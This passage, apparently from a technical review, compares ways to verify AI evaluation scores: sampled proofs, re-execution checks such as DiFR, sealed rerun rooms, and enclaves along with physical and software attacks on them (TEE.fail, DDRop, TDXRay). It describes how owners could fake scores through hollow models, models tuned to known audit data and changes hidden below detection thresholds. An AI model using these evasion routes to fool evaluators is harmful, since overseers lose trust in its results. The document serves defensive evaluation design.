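Those odds are poor for one answer but better for a whole test. To raise its score by 5 percentage points on a 1,000-question test, an owner must falsify at least 50 answers. If each answer gets its own random sample and each false answer contains one false chunk, the evaluator would have a 61% chance of catching at least one of the 50, and a 95% chance if the owner falsified 160. But proving all 1,000 answers on one such server would take more than two weeks. Lim and Yong's method can prove the answers to several questions together, which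 was 6.5 times faster for 12 questions on a small model, but all 12 then share one random sample.

The evaluator has to supply the randomness, because an owner that derives the sample from its own commitments can keep changing a number until the sample misses the false chunk. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. These proofs also don't hide the weights, so they are not yet suitable for a closed model.

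Song, an independent researcher, applies sampling to the software that companies already use to serve their models. FlashProve and Sable prove the computation of a whole-number copy of the model, which eventually picks a different token from the original, so an honest company can't prove the reply it sent. In FlashProve-Next, the serving software runs as usual and records its intermediate results. Afterwards, the company proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation were correct to within normal rounding error. Across 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic from five models, the checks rejected no honest result.

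The default thresholds are loose enough that a company could skip nearly half of the computation, or replace nearly half of the tokens, and still pass. Song chose these thresholds to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model, a substitution that affects almost every block. Lowering them to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, about 6.6 times the work.

Even the stricter setting would not protect a score. If a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before choosing an answer, the answer letter is only 0.2% of the reply, and Song explicitly excludes changes this small from the guarantee. The method is also at an early stage. A proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a GPU, and the mathematical argument that this version reveals nothing is incomplete.

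### Interactive proofs of proximity

When people have to grade a model's replies, grading can cost more than running the model. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a protocol in which the model owner does most of the grading and the evaluator checks a small part of it, in exchange for accepting a small error in the score.

Suppose an owner claims 90% accuracy, and the evaluator wants to catch any claim that is at least 5 percentage points too high. The evaluator draws a large random sample of questions. The owner runs the model on them and reports which answers were correct. After the owner reports, the evaluator picks 60 of the questions at random and grades the answers itself. If the model got only 85% of the sample right, at least 5% of the owner's marks are false. The chance that all 60 checks miss them is at most 0.95⁶⁰,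 or about 5%.

To detect an error of size g, the evaluator has to grade a number of answers proportional to 1/g, while the owner has to grade a number proportional to 1/g². Detecting an error of 1 point instead of 5 would increase the evaluator's checks from about 60 to about 300 and multiply the owner's by 25. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this type can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their version mainly reduces how much data the owner has to send.

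An exaggeration smaller than g may go unnoticed. An honest owner also has a small chance of failing, because a random sample can be unrepresentative. Couteau and colleagues show that this can't be avoided entirely when both sides look at only part of the data.

The evaluator has less grading to do, but it still has to gather the full sample if the questions come from real life, such as conversations with users. If a program generates the questions, the owner and evaluator can derive them from a random number that neither controls, such as a lottery result. The evaluator then needs to generate only the questions it checks. Drawing the number after the owner has committed to the weights would also keep the owner from preparing for those questions. But a model's score on generated questions may differ from its score on real ones.

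Disagreement between graders weakens the method. If the owner's and the evaluator's graders disagree completely on 1% of the replies and agree on the rest, a 5-point margin shrinks to 3, and both sides need nearly three times as many checks. At 2.5% disagreement, the margin disappears. Such disagreement could easily arise in safety tests, where reasonable people often differ about whether a reply is harmful.

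These protocols don't hide the weights or the questions, and the evaluator needs a reliable way to get the model's answers. The owner could provide zero-knowledge proofs for only the 60 answers the evaluator checks. At FlashProve's speed, proving 60 one-token answers would take about ten minutes.

### What a valid proof leaves open

As with homomorphic encryption, the tested model differs somewhat from the one customers use, because the proof applies to the whole-number version in the circuit. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Lim and Yong tested a version of TinyLlama, a smaller relative of Llama-2-70B, that agreed with its original about 85% of the time. Their earlier version, which stored some intermediate results with only 12 bits, produced nonsense, but a proof that it had been run correctly would still have been valid.

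Benchmark scores seem to change much less than individual tokens. Solberg found differences of at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for two Qwen3 models. Differences of this size would be acceptable for most purposes, but not for a model that passes by one point. The owner can publish a comparison of the two versions, but the evaluator can't repeat it without the weights. Serving the whole-number model to customers would remove the difference.

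Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that an owner can also build a small model into a much larger one, and commit to the larger one's weights, so that most of the extra weights have no effect. The owner then runs only the small model, but its answers satisfy the large model's circuit and the proofs are valid. Gong and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in the cryptography, because the answers do follow from the committed weights.

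For the same reason, a hollow model would not falsify a benchmark score. A hollow model would matter if a customer paid by model size or a regulator based rules on size. Gong and colleagues call for additional safeguards that tie a proof to the amount of computation. They also suggest that comparisons with a reference model, or data on the hardware in use, might expose large exaggerations, though they didn't test this.

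A more serious problem for evaluations is that an owner may know the test in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, 2026) showed that such an owner can prepare a model that scores over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The proof of the audit score is valid, and the owner can then prove that it serves the same model to customers. Standard statistical tests did not detect the manipulation. Of the nine published certification schemes they reviewed, six were at least partly vulnerable, often because they used public test data.

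Luck and colleagues fix this by keeping the test data independent of both the model and its training data. They prove that if the owner commits to the model before the evaluator draws fresh questions, a model that passes also meets the standard on new data of the same kind, up to a small error. Reusing the questions would break this guarantee once the owner has learned enough of them. At Sable's price of $64 for a thousand answers, writing new questions would probably cost more than proving the answers.

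## Can checking a random sample replace protecting the whole run?

Even the fastest zero-knowledge proofs take more than 40 times as long as the run they prove, because they cover every step. If the evaluator accepts a small chance of missing a cheat, the owner can run the test at full speed on its usual machines. Equipment that the evaluator trusts then repeats a small random part of the run. A re-execution check of this kind has four steps:

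1. The owner commits to the weights, and the evaluator sends the questions with a random seed for each.
2. The owner runs the model, returns the replies and commits to a record of how it produced them.
3. The evaluator picks some of the replies at random.
4. The trusted equipment runs the committed weights on those questions and compares the results with the record.

The evaluator must pick the sample after the owner has committed, as with sampled proofs. As in Sable, the seed stops the owner from rerunning a question until it gets a reply it likes.

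Checking a reply is also faster than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but the checker already has the full reply and can process all its tokens together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

### How many replies to check

If the owner has altered a fraction f of the replies, one random check misses the alterations with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The evaluator therefore finds at least one altered reply with probability

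1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the owner alters 1% of the replies, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching it, because the chance that all 300 miss is (0.99)³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives the figures for other sample sizes. The last column shows the largest share of replies that could have been altered, with 95% confidence, if every check passes.

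| Replies checked | Chance of detection if 1% are altered | Chance of detection if 0.1% are altered | Largest share that could have escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | About 100% | 95.0% | 0.10% |

If an owner alters a fraction f of the replies, an evaluator needs about 3/f random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered reply. The length of the test hardly matters. If 1% of replies are altered, 300 checks give about a 95% chance whether the test has ten thousand replies or a million. The chance is slightly higher on a short test, because the evaluator never checks the same reply twice. If 10 replies out of 1,000 are altered, for example, 300 checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

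Checking a random sample protects an ordinary accuracy score well. Altering 1% of the answers can move the score by at most one percentage point, which is less than the statistical uncertainty of many benchmarks. As with interactive proofs of proximity, 60 checks would probably catch an owner who added five points to the score.

Safety tests are harder to protect because the result may depend on a few replies. Suppose a model gives 15 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts. The owner could cut the harmful rate from 1.5% to 0.5% by replacing 10 of those replies, or 1% of the total. If the test asks whether the model can complete a dangerous task even once, the owner might need to change only one reply. The evaluator would have to check 950 of the 1,000 replies to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is almost as much work as repeating the whole test.

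The formula also assumes that a check always detects an altered reply. If a check detects one only with probability d, the evaluator has to replace f with f × d. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, gives an extreme example in which a check has only a 1% chance of detecting an altered reply. If the provider alters 10% of its replies, about 3,000 checks still give a 95% chance of catching the provider, provided that the checks never raise a false alarm.

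Whether a 95% chance of detection is enough depends on what the owner stands to lose. Cankaya's overview assumes a covert adversary, a party that cheats only when it expects to get away with it. Such a party won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what it would gain. A company that sells its model to governments and banks has a lot to lose from one proven forgery. But the penalty deters cheating only if forgery can be proven, and a mismatch between two runs can have an innocent cause.

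### Why honest runs differ

Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them slightly changes the result. That order depends on the type of GPU, the software version and how many prompts the server is processing at once. When two tokens are almost tied, these tiny differences can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times on a 235-billion-parameter model with no random sampling, produced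 80 different replies. An evaluator who simply compared texts would often accuse honest owners of cheating.

### How DiFR tells rounding from cheating

Karvonen and colleagues compare the runs token by token. Most serving software picks each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines these numbers, so the checker can add the same ones.

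Suppose the checker calculates a score of 4.0 for "yes" and 3.5 for "no", and the seed gives the random numbers 0.2 and 0.9. Adding these to the scores gives 4.2 and 4.4, so the model should have written "no". If the owner's reply has "no", the gap is zero. If it has "yes", the gap is 0.2, which rounding might explain, though it could hardly explain a gap of 5. The checker then moves on to the next token of the owner's reply, so one disagreement doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

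This method, Token-DiFR, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs known to be honest. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, with nine setups per model and about a million tokens per setup. The honest setups used different GPUs, software and ways of splitting the model across GPUs. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

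The researchers then changed one setting at a time. They measured how well the method separated honest from altered runs when it could flag no more than 1% of the honest ones. These are the results for the two 8-billion-parameter models:

| Change | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | 100–500 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | About 1,000–5,000 |
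| Slightly more random word choice (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | At most a few thousand |

The 30-billion-parameter model was harder to check. The average gap could not reliably reveal the change in temperature when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs, but it could when the checker used the same type of GPU and software as the owner. An evaluator should therefore insist on matching both.

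A 1% false-alarm rate also causes problems when the evaluator tests many replies. If each of 300 replies were tested separately, an honest owner would fail about three of the tests. The evaluator would have to tolerate a few failures, so a dishonest owner could alter a few replies without being caught.

Most of these experiments concern changes that affect the whole run, such as using a cheaper version of the model. But an owner might alter only a few answers, which an average over thousands of tokens could hide. The experiment closest to this case simulated a fault that replaced 1% of the tokens with a random choice from the most likely candidates. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the simple average missed the mildest version of this fault, but a score that gave more weight to rare large gaps detected it. An evaluator should probably use that kind of score. The owner could then change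 an answer without being detected only where the model was almost undecided, which limits how much the owner could gain.

Karvonen and colleagues also developed Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens and doesn't need a shared seed. On its own, however, it is unsuitable for an evaluation, because it can confirm that the model processed a reply but not that the model generated it. An owner could write a harmless reply by hand, run the right model over that text and submit the resulting numbers, which would match perfectly.

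### Making the rerun exact

If the checker could reproduce every bit, it would not need a tolerance within which a cheat could hide changes. One way to achieve this is to make the owner's software always add numbers in the same order, as *EigenAI* (2026) does. This can slow the model down. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites a loss of about 20% for one such method, although the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report very little loss for theirs.

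Cankaya found that the owner usually doesn't need to change its software. Repeated runs on NVIDIA GPUs matched bit for bit when they used the same type of GPU, software, weights, division of the model between GPUs and number of prompts in the batch. Only the number of prompts changes during a run, so it is the only extra number the owner has to record at each step. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed weights that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

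The checker can use a CPU instead of a GPU. Cankaya wrote a CPU program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one test of the attention step with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched the GPU's. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU.

Imitating a GPU is slow, but checking only a small sample keeps the total time manageable. Based on Cankaya's estimates, checking 300 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would keep one large server processor busy for about two and a half days. This assumes the imitation takes ten times as long as the plain arithmetic, which is the minimum Cankaya expects. Nobody has yet run the program on a model of this size.

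Other researchers accept small errors but set a separate limit for each type of operation, as in *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025). Lim and Yong caution that such work doesn't prove in general how the permitted errors combine across a whole transformer. An attacker might be able to combine many small errors, each within its limit, to change the answer.

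### Opening part of a committed computation

An evaluator can also check a random sample of the computation behind a single reply instead of repeating all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the owner commits to every intermediate number in the run. The evaluator then picks one of the output numbers at random, and the owner reveals it along with the numbers and weights that produced it. The evaluator recalculates the output number, picks one of the numbers that produced it at random, checks that number in the same way, and continues back through the layers to the question.

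The checked path has to go all the way back through the model's layers because two similar models often differ noticeably only in their later layers. A check at one random point would usually miss the difference.

For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof on the same computer. Checking took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB.

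The guarantee is much weaker, however. Anchuri and colleagues show that the method can detect when an owner has run a noticeably different model. They also tried to forge the intermediate numbers for Llama-2-7B and tested the forgeries on about 3.5 million paths, and none came close to passing. But if an owner changes only one number in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it. By the 3/f rule, catching the change with 95% probability would take about 12,000 paths. At 3.4 MB each, the proofs would total about 42 GB, roughly three times the size of the model. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

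In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) choose which layers to check by how strongly each affects the output. An owner that knew the choice in advance could cheat in the other layers, so they also propose a version that sometimes picks layers at random. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the owner's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds (about 1% of the time needed to write the reply), compared with 803 seconds for zkLLM. Checking took 12 milliseconds.

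In the paper's attack experiments, which included adding noise to the model and tampering with the prompt, the method detected 96% of the manipulations, compared with 83% for TOPLOC, an earlier method based on the model's last layer. The 96% is an average over the attacks tested, and an owner that designed its own attack might evade detection more often.

Both methods bind the owner to its numbers, but as Lim and Yong point out, a commitment can contain false computation in any part that nobody checks. The same is true of sampled zero-knowledge proofs. An evaluator who checks only some of the replies, and only part of each, has to use f × d in the formula to account for both gaps.

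### Who may see the weights?

A re-execution check needs the model's weights and the sampled questions, and it hides neither. Methods that need less computation also expose the model. Baser and colleagues give the checker the whole model. In Anchuri and colleagues' design, about half of each proof is weights and the hashes that authenticate them, so the evaluator learns more of the model with every check.

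As with a zero-knowledge proof, the model's owner sees all the questions, so the evaluator can use them only once. Sampling therefore replaces only an enclave's guarantee that the right model ran and returned the right replies.

Evaluators can use these checks now if the weights are public. Many evaluators test open models through companies that host them, and the hosted versions are not always faithful to the original. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of Kimi K2 in which tool use on some hosts was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. An evaluator with a copy of the weights could check a few replies with Token-DiFR before trusting a score.

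A closed model has to be rerun somewhere its weights cannot leak. In *EigenAI*, an enclave decrypts the data, repeats the run and erases its secrets. This still requires trust in hardware, but the enclave handles only the sample, so it can be much slower than the machines that ran the test. Checking a sample this way could help with a model spread over many servers, where nobody has measured the overhead of confidential GPUs. For a model that fits on one server, running the entire test in an enclave adds only a few percent overhead and also hides the questions.

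### A facility that both sides inspect

Cankaya's overview describes a way to do the rerun without a chip that both sides trust. The overview comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The design is meant to verify a treaty between rival states, and an evaluation would use it on a smaller scale.

Devices on the network cables of the owner's data center would hash everything that enters or leaves the AI servers. The evaluator would receive only the hashes, and the owner would keep the data. When the evaluator picked a hash, the owner would take the matching data into a sealed room in its own building. The room would contain at least three small computer clusters from different suppliers: one trusted by the owner, one by the evaluator and one by a third party. Each cluster would repeat the computation, and a verdict would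 leave the room only if they all agreed.

The evaluator's cluster would handle the secret weights, so the owner has to be sure that the cluster cannot leak them. The design guards against leaks with simple optical parts that both sides can examine. A splitter made of fused glass fibers gives each side an identical copy of every outgoing message, and one-way links stop data from flowing back. The owner also retransmits each message at a time of its own choosing, because a malicious device could otherwise hide information in the timing.

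A small leak would remain. The evaluator's cluster could deliberately disagree with the others, and the resulting lack of a verdict would convey one bit. The two sides would therefore agree to investigate after a set number of disagreements.

The clusters can use fast commercial GPUs that nobody fully trusts. A small, simple device gives the GPU the question but not the reply the owner claims to have obtained, then compares the GPU's output with that reply. A compromised GPU cannot fake a match because it never receives the claimed reply.

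Nobody has built the complete system, but some of the parts exist. Stock exchanges already record their network traffic with similar devices, and arms-control researchers have built sealed computers that examine a nuclear warhead and reveal only whether it passed. The program for exact reruns is a proof of concept. Cankaya published the overview as a working draft to invite corrections, and lists basic problems that are still open, such as how to install and power the devices securely.

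The room might work better for an evaluation than for a treaty. A treaty has to cover whole data centers, but a test of a few thousand questions could run entirely inside the room. The owner's machines outside would then never receive the questions, and the two sides wouldn't need to check a sample. They would still have to guard and inspect the room, which would be a lot of work for one benchmark score.

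### Sealed devices around the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting the protection around each AI chip instead of around a room. The device, called a flexHEG, is a tamper-proof case that holds the chip, its memory and a second "guarantee" processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this second processor, which can encrypt the data and sign statements about what the chip did. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secrets, including its signing key. It could also destroy the chip by blowing fuses inside it.

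One proposed use of the device is to run evaluations that keep both the model and the test private. It would work much like a confidential GPU, but with an open-source design that anyone could audit and a case meant to withstand attacks by states. Because it would protect the whole run, the evaluator wouldn't need to rely on a sample. The device might also produce evidence that nobody had trained the model to underperform on the test, although the proposal calls this very difficult to do while preserving privacy.

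In April 2025 the flexHEG was still a proposal with several unsolved technical problems, and early versions were expected to be less secure. The closest existing technology is the confidential GPU, which is already on sale. The flexHEG depends on a processor that rival states could both trust. Cankaya advises researchers to give that goal a very low priority because nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw. FlexHEGs would also have to be built into new hardware, whereas the sealed room works with chips that data centers already own.

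## How does the security of these designs compare with that of an enclave?

Trusting an enclave means assuming that the manufacturer has kept its signing keys safe, that the chip's closed hardware and firmware work as described, that the attestation report covers everything that could affect the test, and that no attacker can get at the machine. The alternatives avoid some of these assumptions but add others.

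### What an enclave's security rests on

An enclave's reports are only as trustworthy as the few companies, mainly AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, that certify its keys. Gloria Z considers this dependence the hardest part of an enclave to accept. Requiring keys from several independent parties would spread the trust among them. A chip could also derive its key from tiny random differences in its silicon, so the maker would not have to create and install one.

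Outsiders can't inspect most of the hardware and firmware either. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting the properties of large generative models, assumes that Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's H100 work correctly. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs encrypt bulk data but leave some information about the CPU's messages to the GPU unencrypted. They add that the system's proprietary parts still make it hard to analyze.

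Even if the hardware works, the attestation report may leave something out. Gloria Z points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasized this problem. Feature flags and startup options can change what a program does, so the measurements must include them. In an evaluation, an owner could use an unmeasured setting to tell the model to be extra cautious, and every hash would still match.

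Hashing the weights carelessly could also give two different models the same hash. For example, the numbers from 1 to 6 can fill a table with two rows or three. A hash of the numbers alone would be the same for both tables, although the tables would work differently in a model.

An attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that silently redirect a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented these attacks. The flaw affects WhatsApp's service, and an evaluation that sends its secrets over the same kind of connection could also be vulnerable.

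### Attacks that need physical access

A CPU enclave keeps most of its encrypted data in separate memory modules. In 2025, two groups of researchers attacked the connection to those modules with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and the memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, covered in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes how they then extended WireTap to newer servers.

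| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Exposes protected data on Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Reveals an Intel SGX machine's attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Reveals Intel attestation keys and secrets in AMD enclaves on servers with current DDR5 memory |

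Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI evaluations. It worked on Intel machines that attestation rated as fully up to date, and an attacker with an extracted key can sign a report for any software on any computer. Chuang and colleagues also passed off an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, which would have convinced a user that an unprotected GPU was protected. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that a confidential GPU relies on its paired confidential virtual machine, so an attack on the CPU can undermine both.

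Intel and AMD don't dispute these results but say their products were never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) replied to Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection against altering or replaying data. It declined to issue a formal vulnerability notice, and kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says AMD plans no fix.

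Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. The makers had stated in advance that enclaves don't cover physical attacks, Intel as early as 2021. But customers buy enclaves largely for protection from the cloud provider, which always has physical access.

A full repair would need new hardware. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's older enclaves for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel weakened the encryption so that it could protect up to 1 TB, and has indicated that an update can't change this in existing chips. It recommends an optional integrity mode on recent processors, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM.

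In September 2026, a new attack partly defeated Intel's integrity mode. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install. Once it is installed, an attacker who controls the server's software can do the rest remotely. In Intel's default mode, the attacker can read another customer's confidential virtual machine. The integrity mode blocks that, but the attacker can still start a virtual machine with a back door and obtain a valid report that describes it as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones had only read data from it.

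### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks published in 2026 work without opening the server. All of them require a malicious host that controls the hypervisor, and some also require control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine.

In April, AMD patched against Fabricked, an attack that bypasses its hardware security protections (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). *Mior* (2026) achieves much the same result through a different flaw, and *SKYFALL* recovers data left in the processor's cache. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) attacks Intel's enclaves by tracking which parts of memory a program uses.

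| Attack | Enclave | What the host must control | What the host gains | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and BIOS | Access to memory, and forged reports | Firmware released in April |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Access to memory, and forged reports | Firmware, due to reach server makers in December |
| Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Data passing through the processor, including a disk-encryption key | Firmware, due to reach server makers in November |
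| TDXRay | Intel TDX | Hypervisor | The text of prompts | Changes to the software inside the enclave |

The dates for Mior and Skyfall come from The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), which also reports that Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts. Mior was at least the third attack since October 2025 to corrupt the table in which AMD's chips record who may use each part of memory, and the fix for Fabricked did not prevent Mior. AMD patches the flaws behind such attacks because it promises protection against a malicious BIOS and hypervisor.

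A patch protects an evaluation only if someone checks that the host has installed it. The attestation report should therefore include the firmware version, and both sides should refuse to send secrets to a machine with a known flaw. These checks don't protect against unpublished flaws.

TDXRay directly threatens the secrecy of a test. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table to find its number. The table's layout is public, so a host that can see which entries the tokenizer reads can reconstruct the prompt. This happens on the CPU, so a confidential GPU offers no protection. Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts for Llama 3.2 and Google's open model Gemma 3.

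Intel's threat model excludes leaks of this kind, and AMD's *TDXRay* takes the same position for its enclaves. Hornetz and colleagues therefore propose fixing the software. They built a tokenizer for Llama 3.2 whose memory accesses look the same whatever the prompt, and report that the extra delay is acceptable because running the model still takes most of the time. An evaluator should probably insist on such a tokenizer whenever the model's owner is also the host.

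### When one side hosts the machine

In the Gemini pilot, which used Intel TDX, the model's owner was also the host, so it was in a position to use TDXRay. Google's researchers helped discover TDXRay, Skyfall and DDRop. But the evaluators could not have ruled out such an attack from the attestation report, because TDXRay doesn't change the software the report describes.

A model owner that hosts the machine may be able to read the test and forge the score. The owner controls the building, the BIOS and the hypervisor, and none of the published attacks needs more access than that. If the evaluator hosts the machine, the weights are at risk instead. This is probably worse, because the owner can't make stolen weights secret again, whereas the evaluator can write new questions if the test leaks.

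Renting the machine from a neutral cloud provider only partly solves the problem, because an owner could buy a server, extract the attestation key in its own laboratory, and pose as the neutral provider. According to Chuang and colleagues, some blockchain projects that rely on enclaves are responding by checking that each machine is in a known data center, or by accepting only listed processors. Intel says a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates during attestation.

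With such a check, the evaluation depends partly on the data center's guards and staff, so the hardware doesn't fully replace the trusted third party. An enclave on a neutral host is still much safer than giving the host unencrypted files, since most of its employees can't open a server unnoticed.

### Making the hardware open to inspection

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with enclaves is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. An auditor could visit the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use open designs.

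An open design would let people look for mistakes and deliberate back doors, but they would still need evidence that the factory had followed it, because manufacturing and supply chains remain mostly hidden. Open designs also wouldn't stop an interposer, because chipmakers have already documented the weakness it exploits. Blocking one would take stronger memory encryption, a tamper-proof case like the one proposed for flexHEGs, or both.

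### The designs compared

The table covers only cases where nobody deliberately releases the secrets as part of the result. Split execution has two rows because the risks depend on who runs the GPU.

| Design | Who or what must be trusted | Weights hidden from the evaluator? | Architecture hidden? | Test hidden from the owner? | Score guaranteed? | What follows if an assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
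| Enclave with a confidential GPU | Chip makers, people with physical access and the enclave's software | Yes | Yes, if the owner redacts its code | Yes | Yes, if the enclave does the grading | The host may read both secrets and forge the score |
| Split execution on the owner's GPU | The CPU's maker, people with physical access, the enclave's software and the masks | Yes | Yes, if the owner redacts its code | Yes | Only if the enclave checks the GPU | The owner may read the test and forge the score |
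| Split execution on the evaluator's GPU | The CPU's maker, people with physical access, the enclave's software and the disguise | Only against known attacks | No | Yes | Only if the enclave checks the GPU | The evaluator may keep the weights |
| MPC | The cryptography, often a dealer, and usually both parties' honesty | Yes | No | Yes | Only with committed weights and protection against malicious parties | A dealer may expose secrets, or a dishonest party may change the score |
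| Homomorphic encryption | The cryptography and the owner's honesty | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | The test may leak, or the owner may run another model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and sometimes whoever set it up | Yes, if the proof masks them | Only in part | No | Yes, for the version of the model in the proof | The owner may prove a false score, or the weights may leak |
| Random sampling | The equipment that repeats the sample | Only if that equipment is sealed | Only if that equipment is sealed | No | Except for a small chance of missing changes | Altered replies may escape notice, or the weights may leak |

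Only an enclave and the strictest form of MPC can protect both secrets and the score without relying on either side's honesty, but that form of MPC is still far too slow for a long test. The other designs work best when one side's secret doesn't need protection.

The designs also fail in different ways. An enclave on a single machine holds the weights and the test, so one successful attack can expose both and leave no trace in the report. With homomorphic encryption, the owner keeps the weights, and a broken cipher would expose only the test. A flaw in a proof system could produce a false score, but it wouldn't give the evaluator the weights unless the masking had also failed.

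Split execution is no safer than an enclave in most respects. The CPU still needs an enclave, whose memory holds the masks, the questions and the secret numbers used to check the GPU. An owner that read this memory could recover the test and work out which false results would pass the check. The evaluator must also assume that the enclave never reuses a mask, that any noise is strong enough, and that no one has found a way to defeat a weight disguise.

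In return, the two sides no longer have to trust the GPU's maker. This benefit is limited because split execution still depends on the same kind of processor that TEE.fail attacked, an Intel processor beside the GPU, to defeat NVIDIA's attestation.

### A curious cloud provider

Suppose a neutral company hosts the test and would like to see the weights or the questions, but won't risk its business to get them. Chipmakers designed enclaves for this situation. With current firmware and a safer tokenizer, the company could see them only by using an unpublished flaw or finding an employee willing to install an interposer. Locked cages and cameras make it less likely that an employee could install one.

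The cryptographic designs don't automatically protect against the cloud provider hosting the machines. In MPC, the two parties must not rent their machines from the same provider, because that provider could combine their shares. With homomorphic encryption, the owner's cloud provider can read the weights but not the questions. A provider hosting the machines that make a zero-knowledge proof could see both the weights and the questions.

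Many model owners already trust a cloud provider with their weights, so trusting the provider here may add little risk for them, but the evaluator would be trusting it with the test for the first time.

### An owner that wants a better score

A dishonest owner would want to learn the questions, alter the replies or substitute a safer model. If the owner is also the host, an enclave is poor protection against a determined attempt. The parts for DDRop cost $159, far less than a good safety result could be worth to an AI company. The main obstacle is that several employees might have to take part and keep quiet, and discovery would be a scandal.

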